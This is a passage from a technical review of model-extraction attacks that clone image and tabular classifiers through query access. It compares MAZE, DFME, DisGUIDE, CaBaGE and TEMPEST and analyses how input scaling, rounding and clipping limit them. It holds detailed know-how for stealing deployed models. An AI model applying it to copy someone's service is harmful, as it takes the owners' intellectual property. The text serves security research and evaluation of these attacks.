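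Comparing the two papers' relative accuracies is also misleading. When Truong and colleagues raised their budget to 30 million queries, their CIFAR-10 clone reached 89.9% accuracy, almost the same as MAZE's 89.85%. Its relative accuracy was lower (0.94, against 0.97 for MAZE) only because its victim was more accurate.

### Copying a victim that returns only the top class

Both attacks need soft labels. If a victim returns only the top class, a tiny change to the image almost never changes the answer, so the forward-difference formula gives a slope of zero nearly everywhere. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoid this problem by training the generator with slopes from the clone instead of the victim. The attacker can calculate the clone's slopes exactly, and the method assumes that the clone gradually becomes a good substitute for the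 victim.

Their generator is no longer trained to produce disagreement, and one part of its training rewards variety. For each batch, the attacker averages the clone's probabilities to get a share αⱼ for each class j, and trains the generator to minimize Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. With ten classes, this sum is 0 if the clone gives every image probability 1 of belonging to the same class, and its minimum is about −2.3, when all the shares are equal. This addresses the shortage of examples for some classes that Roberts and colleagues had with noise. The variety term improved the clone's accuracy by about 6%.

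The other part of the training makes the images more like pictures. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's output from a set of example pictures, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as examples. In the data-free version, the examples are 50,000 computer-drawn images of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds, along with busier textures made of up to 100 small shapes. Unlike noise, these images give the generator flat areas and sharp edges to imitate.

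With 8 million hard-label queries, the clone reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.59% for the victim. An earlier hard-label attack needed 4 billion queries to reach 50.18% on a slightly weaker victim. Sanyal and colleagues list MAZE at 45.6% in their main comparison, without saying that the figure comes from Truong and colleagues' reproduction.

The attack still needs the pixel range, but only to shape the generator's output. The generator ends in a tanh, which Sanyal and colleagues say produces images in the "normalised range" of −1 to 1. The attack does not estimate slopes, a step that could push a query outside that range.

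### Fewer queries and fewer assumptions

DisGUIDE, another attack that works with hard labels, reintroduces disagreement without sending the victim extra queries. As *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes it, DisGUIDE trains two clones at once and rewards the generator for images on which they differ. If the clones give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong about the victim. The attacker can calculate this disagreement and its slope exactly, so every query can go towards training the clones. The final clone combines the two.

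CaBaGE keeps this design and makes three changes. It uses eight generators instead of one, so that if some produce too many images of one class, others can compensate. For each batch of queries, it generates 1,000 images and sends only 250, choosing a balanced mix of classes and favouring images on which the clones' predictions differ most. It also stores old images separately for each class and tends to keep the ones that are hardest for the clones.

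The table compares these attacks on CIFAR-10. The figures for DisGUIDE are those given by Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Attack | Source | Answers | Queries | Clone accuracy | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Kariyappa and colleagues | soft labels | 30 million | 89.85% | none |
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | soft labels | 20 million | 88.1% | none |
| DFMS-SL | Sanyal and colleagues | soft labels | 20 million | 91.24% | drawn shapes |
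| DFMS-HL | Sanyal and colleagues | hard labels | 8 million | 84.51% | drawn shapes |
| DisGUIDE | Rosenthal and colleagues | soft labels | 20 million | 94.02% | none |
| DisGUIDE | Rosenthal and colleagues | hard labels | 8 million | 87.93% | none |
| CaBaGE | Rosenthal and colleagues | soft labels | 20 million | 94.36% | none |
| CaBaGE | Rosenthal and colleagues | hard labels | 8 million | 89.28% | none |

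CaBaGE's advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 10 million soft-label queries, its clone reached 75.96% accuracy, compared with 69.47% for DisGUIDE's clone and 77.52% for the victim. CaBaGE needed 2.43 million queries to match DisGUIDE's final accuracy.

Small query budgets are still a serious problem on difficult datasets. With 25,000 queries, CaBaGE trained a clone of a small MNIST classifier to 94.49% accuracy. With 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, its clones reached only 33.35% for one victim and 26.03% for another. Both beat the 10% expected from guessing but are far too low for the clones to be working copies.

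Some of CaBaGE's improvement at small budgets comes not from the three changes but from replay, since it trains on stored images four times as much as DisGUIDE does. When Rosenthal and colleagues gave DisGUIDE the same amount of replay, its accuracy against one MNIST victim rose from 18.11% in their main test to 74.10%, while CaBaGE reached about 86%. On one SVHN victim, DisGUIDE with extra replay beat CaBaGE by 88.37% to 84.14%.

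They also found that the published code for a competing low-budget attack sent several altered versions of each image but counted them as one query. On the CIFAR datasets, the true number of queries was 162 times the stated budget, so the budgets reported in these papers need checking before their results are compared.

The hard-label version of CaBaGE does not assume that the attacker knows the number of classes. It adds a class to the clones whenever the victim returns a new label. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the attacker then knows only the general task and the input format, which is images of certain dimensions. From this, the attacker can still assume the usual pixel range of 0 to 255. Rosenthal and colleagues say it is not yet known how well such attacks work on anything other than images.

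More recent work has focused on making the training of the generator and clone more stable. Nguyen and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, to reduce swings in the clone's accuracy during an attack. Their attack, MetaDFME, trains the generator to keep features that are useful throughout the attack and adapt the rest to the current clone. They report more stable performance and higher accuracy than the previous best method on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All four are image datasets with the standard pixel scale, so these results do not show how the attack performs when the range is unknown.

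### Adding knowledge of what pictures look like

Sanyal and colleagues' attack produces a more accurate clone when its discriminator is trained on real photographs instead of drawn shapes. In the hard-label setting on CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy rose from 84.51% with shapes to 92.06% with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to the victim's. With photographs from only 10 such classes, it reached 85.53%, barely better than with shapes.

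The difference was far greater when the attack targeted a CIFAR-100 classifier. The victim's accuracy was 78.52%, and the clone reached 43.56% with drawn shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs. The generator had the correct pixel range in both cases, so the extra 29 percentage points must have come from what the photographs showed.

Kariyappa and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by giving the attacker 100 random examples from the victim's training set. This variant, called MAZE-PD, is no longer data-free. It uses the examples to make the generator's images more realistic, and some then resemble a garment, a traffic sign or a car. To reach a relative accuracy of 0.90, MAZE-PD needed 10 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on the traffic signs, instead of 30 million on each. With the full budget, its relative accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.0.

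An attacker can get this knowledge from a pretrained image model without collecting any pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to produce a fixed set of queries. *DiMEx* (2026) instead searches the latent space of a pretrained diffusion model. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step, and its latent space is the set of compact codes it builds them from. Searching these codes lets the attacker look for useful queries that stay close to realistic pictures.

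An attack that uses a diffusion model relies on even more prior knowledge than MAZE or DFME. The diffusion model has learned from real photographs how objects, textures and backgrounds look, and it produces pictures on a standard pixel scale. An attacker copying a blood-test classifier in the same way would first need a model that had learned what blood-test records look like, including their units.

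## What a victim answers when queries arrive on the wrong scale

A service that receives numbers on the wrong scale will often rescale them, classify the result and return a label anyway. An attacker who fills every field with values between 0 and 1 may therefore collect millions of labels without seeing an error message. How useful those labels are depends on the queries' values after rescaling and on the kind of model.

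### Where the queries land

Standardisation turns a raw value x into z = (x − μ)/σ. If an attacker's queries run from l to h, the model receives values from

(l − μ)/σ to (h − μ)/σ

which is an interval of width (h − l)/σ. Queries from 0 to 1 start at −μ/σ and cover a width of 1/σ. The feature's mean and standard deviation therefore determine where the queries fall and how far they spread, and the attacker knows neither.

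In an invented example, the owner of a diabetes classifier standardised glucose with a mean of 120 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30. A query of 0 reaches the model as (0 − 120)/30 = −4.00, and a query of 1 as (1 − 120)/30 = −3.97. If glucose is roughly normally distributed, about 95% of patients lie between −2 and 2, or 60 to 180 mg/dL. Queries between 0 and 1 cover a strip only 0.03 wide, far below almost every patient. If the diagnosis changes at about 140 mg/dL (z = 0.67), no query comes near the decision boundary.

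A hypothetical image service accepts pixel values from 0 to 255 and rescales them to between −1 and 1 by computing x/127.5 − 1. If an attacker sends values from 0 to 1, the network receives values from −1 to −0.992, so every image is within one grey level of black. Low contrast may explain why even uniform noise over the whole valid range failed on MNIST, and here the contrast would be 255 times lower.

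The image attacker can fix this mistake by multiplying every query by 255, but no single factor works for tabular data whose features have different units. The table below adds two more invented features to the diabetes classifier, a ratio of two measurements and a marker that occurs in very small concentrations.

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | z for queries from 0 to 1 | Queries within 2 standard deviations of the mean |
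|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 120 | 30 | −4.00 to −3.97 | none |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 to 2 | all |
| Marker | 0.05 | 0.01 | −5 to 95 | 4% |

The queries happen to suit the ratio. They span 100 standard deviations of the marker but only a thirtieth of a standard deviation of glucose, a 3,000-fold difference. Most of the variation in the victim's answers would probably come from the marker, and the clone would have almost no evidence about glucose. Multiplying the queries by 200 would give glucose a sensible range but would stretch the ratio to z = 798 and the marker to z = 19,995.

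### Rejected, clipped and converted queries

*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, a 2019 paper on fooling classifiers, divides a prediction service into preprocessing, a neural network and postprocessing. It notes that earlier work on such attacks typically left out the preprocessing, so queries reached the network unchanged. In a real service, preprocessing can alter or block a query on the wrong scale.

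A service that checks its inputs may reject a glucose level of 0.4. The attacker gets no label, but does learn that the value was unacceptable. Clipping, which replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit, is harder to notice. If the owner of the diabetes classifier had used min–max normalisation with limits of 60 and 200, glucose queries from 0 to 1 would become values from −0.43 to −0.42. Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 would then turn all of them into 0. If the same happened to every feature, the model would receive the same record each time and return the same answer to every query.

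Clipping can also erase detail from queries whose pixel values are too large. If an attacker sends whole numbers from 0 to 255 to an image service that expects −1 to 1, clipping leaves 0 as it is, which is mid-grey on that scale, and changes every other value to 1, which is white. Random images would become almost entirely white.

Converting between number formats causes other errors. A generator that ends in tanh produces negative values, but the usual 8-bit pixel format has no negative numbers. Depending on the program, a value of −1 may cause an error, become 0, or wrap around to 255, which would turn the darkest possible pixel white. *MLModelScope* (2020), which describes a platform for testing models, found that the result can also depend on whether a program normalises an image before or after converting its bytes to decimal numbers. For example, dividing 200 by 255 gives 0.78 in decimal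 arithmetic but 0 in whole-number arithmetic.

### How much the model's answers reveal

A decision tree sorts records by comparing one feature at a time with a cut-off, such as whether glucose is above 127. If every cut-off in the tree is above 1, queries with values from 0 to 1 all follow the same path to the same leaf, and the victim returns the same class and probabilities for each one. Soft labels don't help, because every input that reaches a leaf gets the same probabilities. If the tree also contained the ratio from the table, with a cut-off of 0.47, the queries could show only the effect of that cut-off.

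A neural network's answers usually change a little even over a narrow interval, but an attacker can learn from them only how the network behaves in that interval. Many networks are built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. In the diabetes example, a unit might stay at zero until glucose exceeds 150 mg/dL and then add to the score for diabetes. Queries below 1 mg/dL never activate it, so the attacker learns nothing about its weight, however precise the probabilities are. A clone trained on these answers could match the victim perfectly on every query and still be useless on real patients' data.

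Pixel values that are far too large cause saturation, in which a model's output stays at its limit. Multiplying an already large image by 100 tends to multiply its logits by about 100. Logits of 2, 0 and −2 would become 200, 0 and −200, which give the second class a probability of e^−200, or about 10^−87. The common 32-bit format cannot store a positive number smaller than about 10^−45, so the service returns probabilities of exactly 1, 0 and 0.

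A saturated soft label contains no more information than a hard label. Truong and colleagues' method for recovering logits also fails, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. Small changes to the image leave the probabilities at 1, 0 and 0, so an attacker cannot estimate the victim's slope by comparing two nearby queries.

A modest overshoot does less damage, as Roberts and colleagues found with normally distributed noise on MNIST.

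### Models that an attacker can solve from a narrow interval

The equation-solving attack on logistic regression works with inputs on almost any scale, so queries from a narrow interval can be enough. Suppose the diabetes classifier is a logistic regression that uses only glucose and computes the log-odds of diabetes, log(p/(1 − p)) for probability p, as 1.5z − 0.5. A query of 0 returns a probability of 0.001501, or log-odds of −6.50. A query of 1 returns 0.001578, or log-odds of −6.45.

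The log-odds rise by 0.05 per mg/dL, so they reach zero, where both diagnoses are equally likely, at 6.50/0.05 = 130 mg/dL. This is the true border, because z is then 1/3 and 1.5z − 0.5 is zero. The attacker has found it using two queries with values no patient could have, without knowing the mean or the standard deviation.

This calculation needs precise answers, as rounding the two probabilities shows:

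| Probabilities returned | Answers to queries of 0 and 1 | Estimated border |
|---|---|---|
| full precision | 0.001501…, 0.001578… | 130 mg/dL |
| five decimal places | 0.00150, 0.00158 | 125 mg/dL |
| four decimal places | 0.0015, 0.0016 | 101 mg/dL |
| three decimal places | 0.002, 0.002 | none |
| hard label | healthy, healthy | none |

The same rounding would matter much less if the attacker knew the range. Queries of 100 and 160 would return probabilities of 0.182 and 0.818 to three decimal places, from which the attacker could calculate that the border is at 130.

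Deep networks seldom allow this shortcut, because different units are active in different regions. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that the only neural networks Tramèr and colleagues had shown it to work on were single-layer ones with 20 neurons.

### The scale of the clone's own inputs

The attacker also has to choose a scale for the clone. Tasumi and colleagues argue that if an attacker normalises data without knowing its range, the clone will stop improving unless the normalisation matches the victim's. This conflates two problems. Queries on the wrong scale don't get the attacker the answers it needs, whereas a mismatch between the two models' scales only makes the answers harder to learn from.

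A clone can, in principle, make up for a linear mismatch in its first layer. If the victim uses z = (x − μ)/σ and the clone uses y = (x − m)/s, then

z = (s/σ)y + (m − μ)/σ

so the clone can reproduce any weighted sum of the victim's inputs by changing its own weights and adding a constant.

The victim standardizes glucose with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. An attacker who guesses 100 and 50 turns a reading of 180 into y = 1.6, whereas the victim turns it into z = 2. If a first-layer unit in the victim multiplies z by 0.6, the clone can multiply y by 1.0 and subtract 0.4 to get the same result, 1.2. A convolutional clone can make the same adjustment except near the edges of the image, where networks commonly add a border of zeros, because zero may stand for a different shade of grey on each scale.

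The clone has to learn these weights by gradient descent. If it takes raw glucose values, it needs a weight of 0.6/30 = 0.02. For the marker from the table, an equally sensitive unit would need a weight of 0.6/0.01 = 60. A training step that suits one weight will be far too large or too small for the other, so poor scaling can slow down or spoil the training even though a good clone exists. The attacker can try other scales without sending more queries, since the stored inputs and answers stay the same.

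Rescaling the queries cannot make up for a lack of queries at realistic values. If an attacker draws queries uniformly from 0 to 1 and standardises them by their own mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.29), the clone trains on values between about −1.7 and 1.7. The same scaling turns a patient's glucose level of 148 into about 511, so the clone's prediction for that patient would be an extrapolation far beyond its training data.

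### How units and rounding affect estimated slopes

MAZE and DFME compare the victim's answers to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so they need those answers to reflect a very small change. If the attacker uses pixel values from 0 to 1 but the service expects 0 to 255, the service's preprocessing divides the shift by 127.5. A typical pixel then moves by about 0.00000014 on the scale from −1 to 1, instead of 0.00002. This is only two or three times the smallest difference that 32-bit arithmetic can represent near −1, so rounding errors could hide much of the effect.

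Different units also make the estimates uneven. Suppose the loss rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation of either glucose or the marker. In raw units, the slopes are 0.02 for glucose and 60 for the marker. A random step of similar size in both features would show almost only the marker's effect, so the generator would learn to vary the marker and largely ignore glucose.

Rounding can be a problem even when the attacker knows the pixel range. Both papers use a step of 0.001, which moves a typical pixel by about 0.0023 grey levels, and the tanh can only make the change smaller. A service that accepts 8-bit images stores only whole grey levels, so rounding would erase nearly all these changes.

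The step would carry a few values across a nearby rounding boundary, and each of these would jump by a whole level. Neither paper measured this effect, but its size can be roughly estimated by assuming that the values are spread evenly between boundaries and the directions are random. The chance of a jump then equals the average size of the change in levels, about 0.0018, so an average of 5.6 of the 3,072 values would jump.

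The victim would therefore receive a very different step from the one the attacker intended. The intended step is 0.13 grey levels long, while the rounded one is about √5.6 = 2.4 grey levels long, nearly 19 times as much. The two steps are also almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.05. If the victim's slope depends on many pixels, its response would have the correct sign only about 52% of the time. That is close to random, and Truong and colleagues could not copy a CIFAR-10 classifier using random signs. Signs that are right 52% of the time might work somewhat better, since small advantages add up over many images, but the attacker would still lose most of the information about the slope's direction.

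A larger step may solve the rounding problem. With a step of about 0.43, a typical pixel moves by one grey level, and the rounded step points in roughly the intended direction. The estimate of the victim's slope is then useful only if the slope stays fairly constant over that distance. The attacker can also avoid the problem by sending decimal values directly to the network, if the service allows it, or by training the generator with the clone's slopes, as Sanyal and colleagues do.

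Some models round their inputs internally. Developers often convert networks to 8-bit whole numbers so that they run faster on phones. In *ML-EXray*, a 2021 paper on finding faults in deployed models, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, give the basic conversion as

q = (x − min)/(max − min) × 255

stored as a whole number, where min and max usually come from a set of example inputs. If the examples cover too narrow a range, the conversion clips ordinary values at 0 or 255. If they include an extreme value, ordinary inputs may share so few levels that the model can't tell them apart. An attacker would need larger steps to estimate slopes through a model of this kind.

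Compression is another source of noise when the attacker has to send an image file. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues on mobile devices, in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on one or more devices. File compression and the processing of camera images both contributed. These differences can change the top class, so they could easily hide the effect of a step that moves each pixel by 0.002 grey levels.

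### Tests with wrongly scaled inputs

Most evidence about wrongly scaled inputs comes from developers whose own apps prepare images incorrectly. The image classifiers in *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) all normalised pixels by the formula (x − μ)/σ, but with different values of μ and σ. The values of these constants and the order of the colour channels affected accuracy much more than the resizing method did.

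Qiu and colleagues ran image classifiers on two phone models, using standard test photographs and introducing one error at a time in preparing the input. When a network expected values from −1 to 1 and received values from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by up to 20%. The wrong colour order reduced accuracy by 7–19%, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees reduced it by 21–39%. Errors in normalisation or colour order lowered object detectors' scores by up to 4%. Wrong normalisation significantly harmed speech recognition, while preparation errors had smaller effects on image segmentation and text classification.

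The wrong scale caused no run-time error. Black pixels became mid-grey while white pixels stayed white, so the photographs looked washed out but were still partly recognisable. An attacker who made this mistake would query the victim with only the brighter half of the valid range and would probably still learn something. But the experiment measured the victim's accuracy on real photographs, not a clone's accuracy, and it can't show what happens when queries cover only 1/255 of the valid range instead of half.

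Deployed models can also return constant answers without any warning. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 36.2% of the faults it examined first appeared when the app ran the model. Of these, 35.5% gave unexpected results without an error message, and in some cases the app returned the same result for every input. Qiu and colleagues also saw constant outputs from 8-bit models and traced them to faulty operations inside the network. An attacker who keeps receiving the same answer therefore cannot be sure that the input scale is the cause.

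There appears to be no published test of an attack that copies an image classifier without knowing the pixel range, though it would be simple to give the generator the wrong limits and compare the resulting clones. *Stealthy Imitation* (2024) comes closest, but its victims are control policies, which turn measurements of a system's state into actions. It presents the first attack designed to copy such a policy without knowing the input range or having access to the policy's environment. A version of DFME adapted to this task failed, but because the attacker lacked both the range and the environment, the failure does not show how much the missing range mattered by itself.

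## Evidence from classifiers of tabular data

A fair test of an attack made without knowing the input range needs data with no standard scale. Tasumi and colleagues came close to this when they attacked four classifiers of census and medical records with TEMPEST, which creates queries from published statistics instead of real records. With 500 queries, TEMPEST produced good copies of the three two-class models. But the random queries they used for comparison were on roughly the right scale, so the experiment does not measure what an attacker loses by not knowing the scale.

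### Drawing queries from published statistics

Tasumi and colleagues argue that MAZE and DFME work only if the attacker can normalise queries exactly as the victim does. TEMPEST avoids this requirement by sending plausible raw values and leaving the service to normalise them. The attacker can get these values from published statistics, such as mean annual income or mean height and weight by age and sex.

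In TEMPEST, the attacker collects summary statistics for each feature and generates records from them. It draws values from a normal distribution if it has the mean and variance, or uniformly between the minimum and maximum if it has those instead. The attacker sends the records to the victim, then normalises its own copy and trains the clone on the victim's answers.

The choice of statistics can matter a great deal. Suppose glucose readings have a mean of 120 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30, with a minimum of 50 and a maximum of 400 that comes from a single patient. The normal distribution puts about 95% of queries between 60 and 180, where most patients are, while the uniform distribution puts 63% of them above 180. But the normal distribution can produce impossible values. If insulin had a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 115, about 24% of queries would have a negative insulin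 level, and a service might reject them.

Both methods treat each feature separately, so they ignore how features are related. A cell nucleus with a large radius also has a large area, but TEMPEST may combine a large radius with a small area. The victim model will still classify this record, but its prediction may reveal little about real tumours.

### The datasets and the comparison attack

The four victim models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether a tumour is malignant (Cancer), whether a Pima woman has diabetes (Diabetes), and which of 16 heart-rhythm classes a patient belongs to (Arrhythmia). The table also gives the accuracy of a model that always predicts the most common class in the full dataset.

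| Dataset | Features | Records | Classes | Always answering the commonest class | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 32,600 | 2 | 76% | 81.7% |
| Cancer | 32 | 569 | 2 | 63% | 98.9% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 768 | 2 | 65% | 76.1% |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 452 | 16 | 54% | 64.3% |

The feature counts for Cancer and Diabetes are probably too high. Tasumi and colleagues refer elsewhere to eight features in Diabetes, and *TabKD* counts 30 in the same cancer dataset. The higher counts probably include the diagnosis and, for Cancer, a record number.

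Each victim and its clone were three-layer networks with 90 units in the hidden layer. Both standardised their inputs and trained for 30 epochs. One fifth of each dataset trained the victim, three fifths tested the clone, and the remaining fifth supplied the "public" statistics. Categorical features in Adult have no mean, so the attacker picked their values at random from the records.

This split left very little training data for some victims. The Arrhythmia victim was trained to distinguish 16 classes using data from about 90 patients, with 279 features each. An earlier Japanese version of the paper, *TEMPEST* (Tatsumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021; the first author is the same, but the name is spelled differently), gives two accuracies for a standardised Arrhythmia victim, 64.3% and 58.44%. Differences of a few points on this dataset may therefore be due to chance.

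The main comparison was with an attack that starts from real examples. Tasumi and colleagues call this attack PRADA, but Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, gave that name to a method for detecting extraction attacks, which they presented alongside their own attack. The attacker trains a first clone on the victim's outputs for a few real examples. The attacker then uses the clone's gradients to move each example towards another class, sends the altered examples to the victim, and retrains the clone on all the outputs. Repeating these steps can turn 100 starting images into about 100,000 queries.

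The attacker can learn the scale of every feature from the real examples, but still has to choose a sensible step size. Juuti and colleagues tried steps of 25.5/255 and 64/255, and used the same size for every pixel. In raw tabular data, a single step size could change one feature drastically and another hardly at all. Neither version of the TEMPEST paper gives the step size used for tables.

For the tabular tests, PRADA started with 10 real records per class, or 76 in total for Arrhythmia. The paper describes such records as part of the victim's training data. If so, the attacker had most of the roughly 90 records used to train the Arrhythmia victim.

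### How well TEMPEST worked

On all four datasets, queries based on the mean and variance produced clones with higher accuracy and fidelity than queries based on the minimum and maximum. Tasumi and colleagues attribute this to the queries better matching the victim's training data, which is plausible because a single extreme record can widen a uniform distribution set by the minimum and maximum.

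They also measured how much TEMPEST improved when real records replaced a tenth of its queries. Subtracting the reported gains gives the results for TEMPEST on its own:

| Dataset | Queries | Clone accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20 | 73.8% | 80.4% |
| Adult | 500 | 79.2% | 88.3% |
| Cancer | 20 | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Cancer | 500 | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Diabetes | 20 | 73.6% | 85.7% |
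| Diabetes | 500 | 76.8% | 93.8% |
| Arrhythmia | 76 | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| Arrhythmia | 1,900 | 59.4% | 70.4% |

These attacks used far fewer queries than the image attacks, which needed millions. At Google's 2016 price, 500 queries would have cost 25 cents. The Cancer clone was almost as accurate as its victim and agreed with it on 99.1% of test records.

The Adult and Arrhythmia results are less impressive when compared with always predicting the most common class. The Adult clone's 79.2% is about three points better than always predicting an income of $50,000 or less. On Arrhythmia, TEMPEST reached 47.2% with 380 queries, which is worse than calling every patient normal. With 1,900 queries, it did about five points better than that baseline.

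TEMPEST and PRADA performed about equally well overall. When the number of queries matched PRADA's starting sample, TEMPEST was less accurate, but by no more than five points. With more queries, TEMPEST was more accurate on Diabetes and Arrhythmia, while PRADA was more accurate on Adult and Cancer at 2,500 queries. Fidelity was higher for PRADA on Adult and Diabetes, and for TEMPEST on Cancer and Arrhythmia.

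PRADA might have done better with other training settings. In tests on MNIST, Juuti and colleagues trained clones on 100 real images before creating any artificial queries. These clones' agreement with the victim was 40.0% with an older attack's fixed settings and 82.9% when they searched for better ones. Tasumi and colleagues used a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, so their comparison may underestimate what an attacker could do with real records.

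Even a few real records improved TEMPEST. On Cancer, replacing two of the 20 queries with one real record from each class raised accuracy from 89.3% to 94.3%. On Arrhythmia, including 113 real records among 1,900 queries raised fidelity from 70.4% to 77.0%. Real records preserve the relationships between features, which probably explains part of the gain. With 500 queries, the gains on the other three datasets nearly disappeared.

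The source of the 113 records is unclear. The victim's training set had only about 90, so if the split was as described, some of the records must have come from elsewhere.

### Matching the victim's normalisation

Tatsumi and colleagues also attacked victims that used min–max normalisation, and trained clones with both methods. They report that clones of both kinds of victim generally did best when their queries were generated from means and variances and their normalisation matched the victim's.

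This result concerns training the clone, not finding the right range for queries. An attacker can train a clone with each normalisation on the same answers, but choosing the better one is harder without real test data. The attacker could hold back some artificial records and check how often each clone agrees with the target on them, but the clone that does best on these records may not do best on real patients.

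The attacker might also guess which method the owner would prefer. In tests by Tatsumi and colleagues, standardisation gave a more accurate victim than min–max normalisation on Cancer (99.31% against 91.55%) and Diabetes (75.89% against 70.32%). The two methods gave equal accuracy on Adult, and min–max gave higher accuracy on Arrhythmia (62.14% against 58.44%).

### Random queries on nearly the right scale

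Tasumi and colleagues compared TEMPEST with an attack they call "data-free", after MAZE and DFME. This attack drew random values from 0 to 1, without a generator, and treated them as already normalised.

On Adult and Diabetes, the random attack produced clones about as accurate as TEMPEST's, even with few queries. Tatsumi and colleagues say the same of Cancer. On Arrhythmia, the random attack did much worse than both TEMPEST and PRADA. They attribute this to random values representing the training data poorly when there are so many features.

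The random attack on Arrhythmia already used values of the right order of magnitude for the network, so the result does not show the effect of an unknown input range. The table compares the attacks with the one needed to test the paper's argument.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Values that reach the network |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | real records | real records and altered copies |
| TEMPEST, normal | mean and variance of each feature | mostly −2 to 2 |
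| TEMPEST, uniform | minimum and maximum of each feature | spread across each feature's range |
| Random "data-free" | approximate normalised scale | 0 to 1 |
| Range withheld (not run) | no information about scale | depends on each feature's mean and deviation |

The random attack also covered only part of the input range. The victim models used standardised data, so 0 is a feature's mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Only 34% of a normally distributed feature's values lie in that interval, and with eight independent features of this kind, only about one record in 5,000 would have all its values there. The random queries therefore missed nearly all realistic combinations, including any with a below-average value, but the attack still worked about as well as TEMPEST on Diabetes.

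One possible reason is that the Diabetes victim was close to linear. The effect of raising glucose would then be about the same at every level, and a clone could learn it from a small part of the range. This resembles the equation-solving attack on logistic regression, which can work with inputs on almost any scale. The experiment does not test this explanation.

The description of the random attack is somewhat unclear. Tatsumi and colleagues say that it does not take the victim's normalisation into account, which could mean that the service normalised the values again. Glucose queries from 0 to 1 would then have been far below any patient's level, and it would be surprising for the attack to match TEMPEST on Diabetes. If the service did normalise them again, the result counts against the paper's argument, because the attack worked on the wrong scale. The English version describes the values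 as normalised data, which fits the Diabetes result better.

Other experiments support the view that random queries fail when there are many features, even if the range is known. Juuti and colleagues tested an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that starts with random images and then searches between them for class boundaries. The pixels were on a known scale from −1 to 1. After 102,400 queries, the clone's agreement with the victim, measured by a score that gives every class equal weight, was only 6.3% on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, and 0.2% on GTSRB traffic signs. Yet on random inputs, the MNIST clone matched the victim better than clones from the other attacks compared at that stage, because it had learned how the victim classifies noise rather than digits.

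The number of features may not be the only reason for the poor result on Arrhythmia. That dataset also has 16 classes instead of two, and the fewest records. The classifier may rarely predict some classes when queries are confined to the upper side of every feature, as happened with noise images and the digit 6. Separating these causes would require varying the number of features while keeping the task and the number of classes the same.

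The random attack is also a poor substitute for MAZE or DFME. On CIFAR-10, MAZE produced a good copy, while a copy trained on random noise from the same pixel range did no better than guessing. A generator might have found much better queries for Arrhythmia too. Tasumi and colleagues ran neither attack, so their results don't show how well either one copies tabular classifiers or how much a wrong range would weaken the attack.

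A researcher could test the effect of the input range by attacking a service that accepts raw records, once with a generator set to the correct limits for every feature and once with a generator limited to 0 to 1. If the victim, query budget and clone were the same in both attacks, the difference in fidelity would show how much the wrong range reduces it.

### Published statistics in practice

In the main experiments, the "public" statistics came from the same dataset as the victim's training records, so they described the same population and used the same units and measurement methods. The fifth of the Diabetes dataset used for statistics contained about 154 patients, as did the victim's training set. The means of two random samples that size typically differ by about 0.11 standard deviations, so the attacker had nearly the same scaling constants as the victim.

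Real published statistics may cover different people than the victim's dataset or use different definitions. Tatsumi and colleagues wrote that they looked for real statistics suited to their datasets and found none. The later English version of their paper includes one trial with real statistics, for the Diabetes victim.

For that trial, Tasumi and colleagues looked up the mean and variance of glucose, blood pressure, insulin, body-mass index and age among people with diabetes. The figures came from two medical papers on the Pima population, a better match than many attackers could expect. But the title of one paper refers to Pima men, while everyone in the Diabetes dataset is a woman. For the other three features, the attacker drew random values from 0 to 1.

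The clone's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than in the main experiments, and its fidelity was about 30 points lower. Tasumi and colleagues mainly blame the use of statistics from diabetic patients only. The queries resembled diabetic patients, so the victim mostly returned positive diagnoses, and the clone had little chance to learn what a healthy patient looks like. They add that the clone's normalisation was based on diabetic patients, while the victim's was based on everyone.

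The difference in normalisation may matter less than they suggest, because a clone can adjust to different scaling constants but can't make up for a lack of examples from healthy patients. An experiment that took its statistics from only the diabetic patients in the held-out fifth would show how much of the loss was due to that lack.

The three features without statistics could also have caused some of the loss. One of them is skin-fold thickness, which has a mean of about 21 mm and a standard deviation of about 16 mm in the dataset. Raw values from 0 to 1 would span only 0.06 standard deviations and lie well below the mean. The paper does not make clear whether the values were raw or already normalised. If they were raw, this trial included features on the wrong scale, but their effect can't be separated from that of the one-sided statistics.

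The clone correctly diagnosed every diabetic patient, which Tasumi and colleagues consider promising, but a model that calls everyone diabetic would do the same. About 35% of patients in the full dataset have diabetes, so a clone with roughly 60% accuracy that finds all of them must misdiagnose about three-fifths of the healthy patients. The authors expect better results from also using statistics for healthy patients, but they did not test this.

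### TEMPEST on handwritten digits

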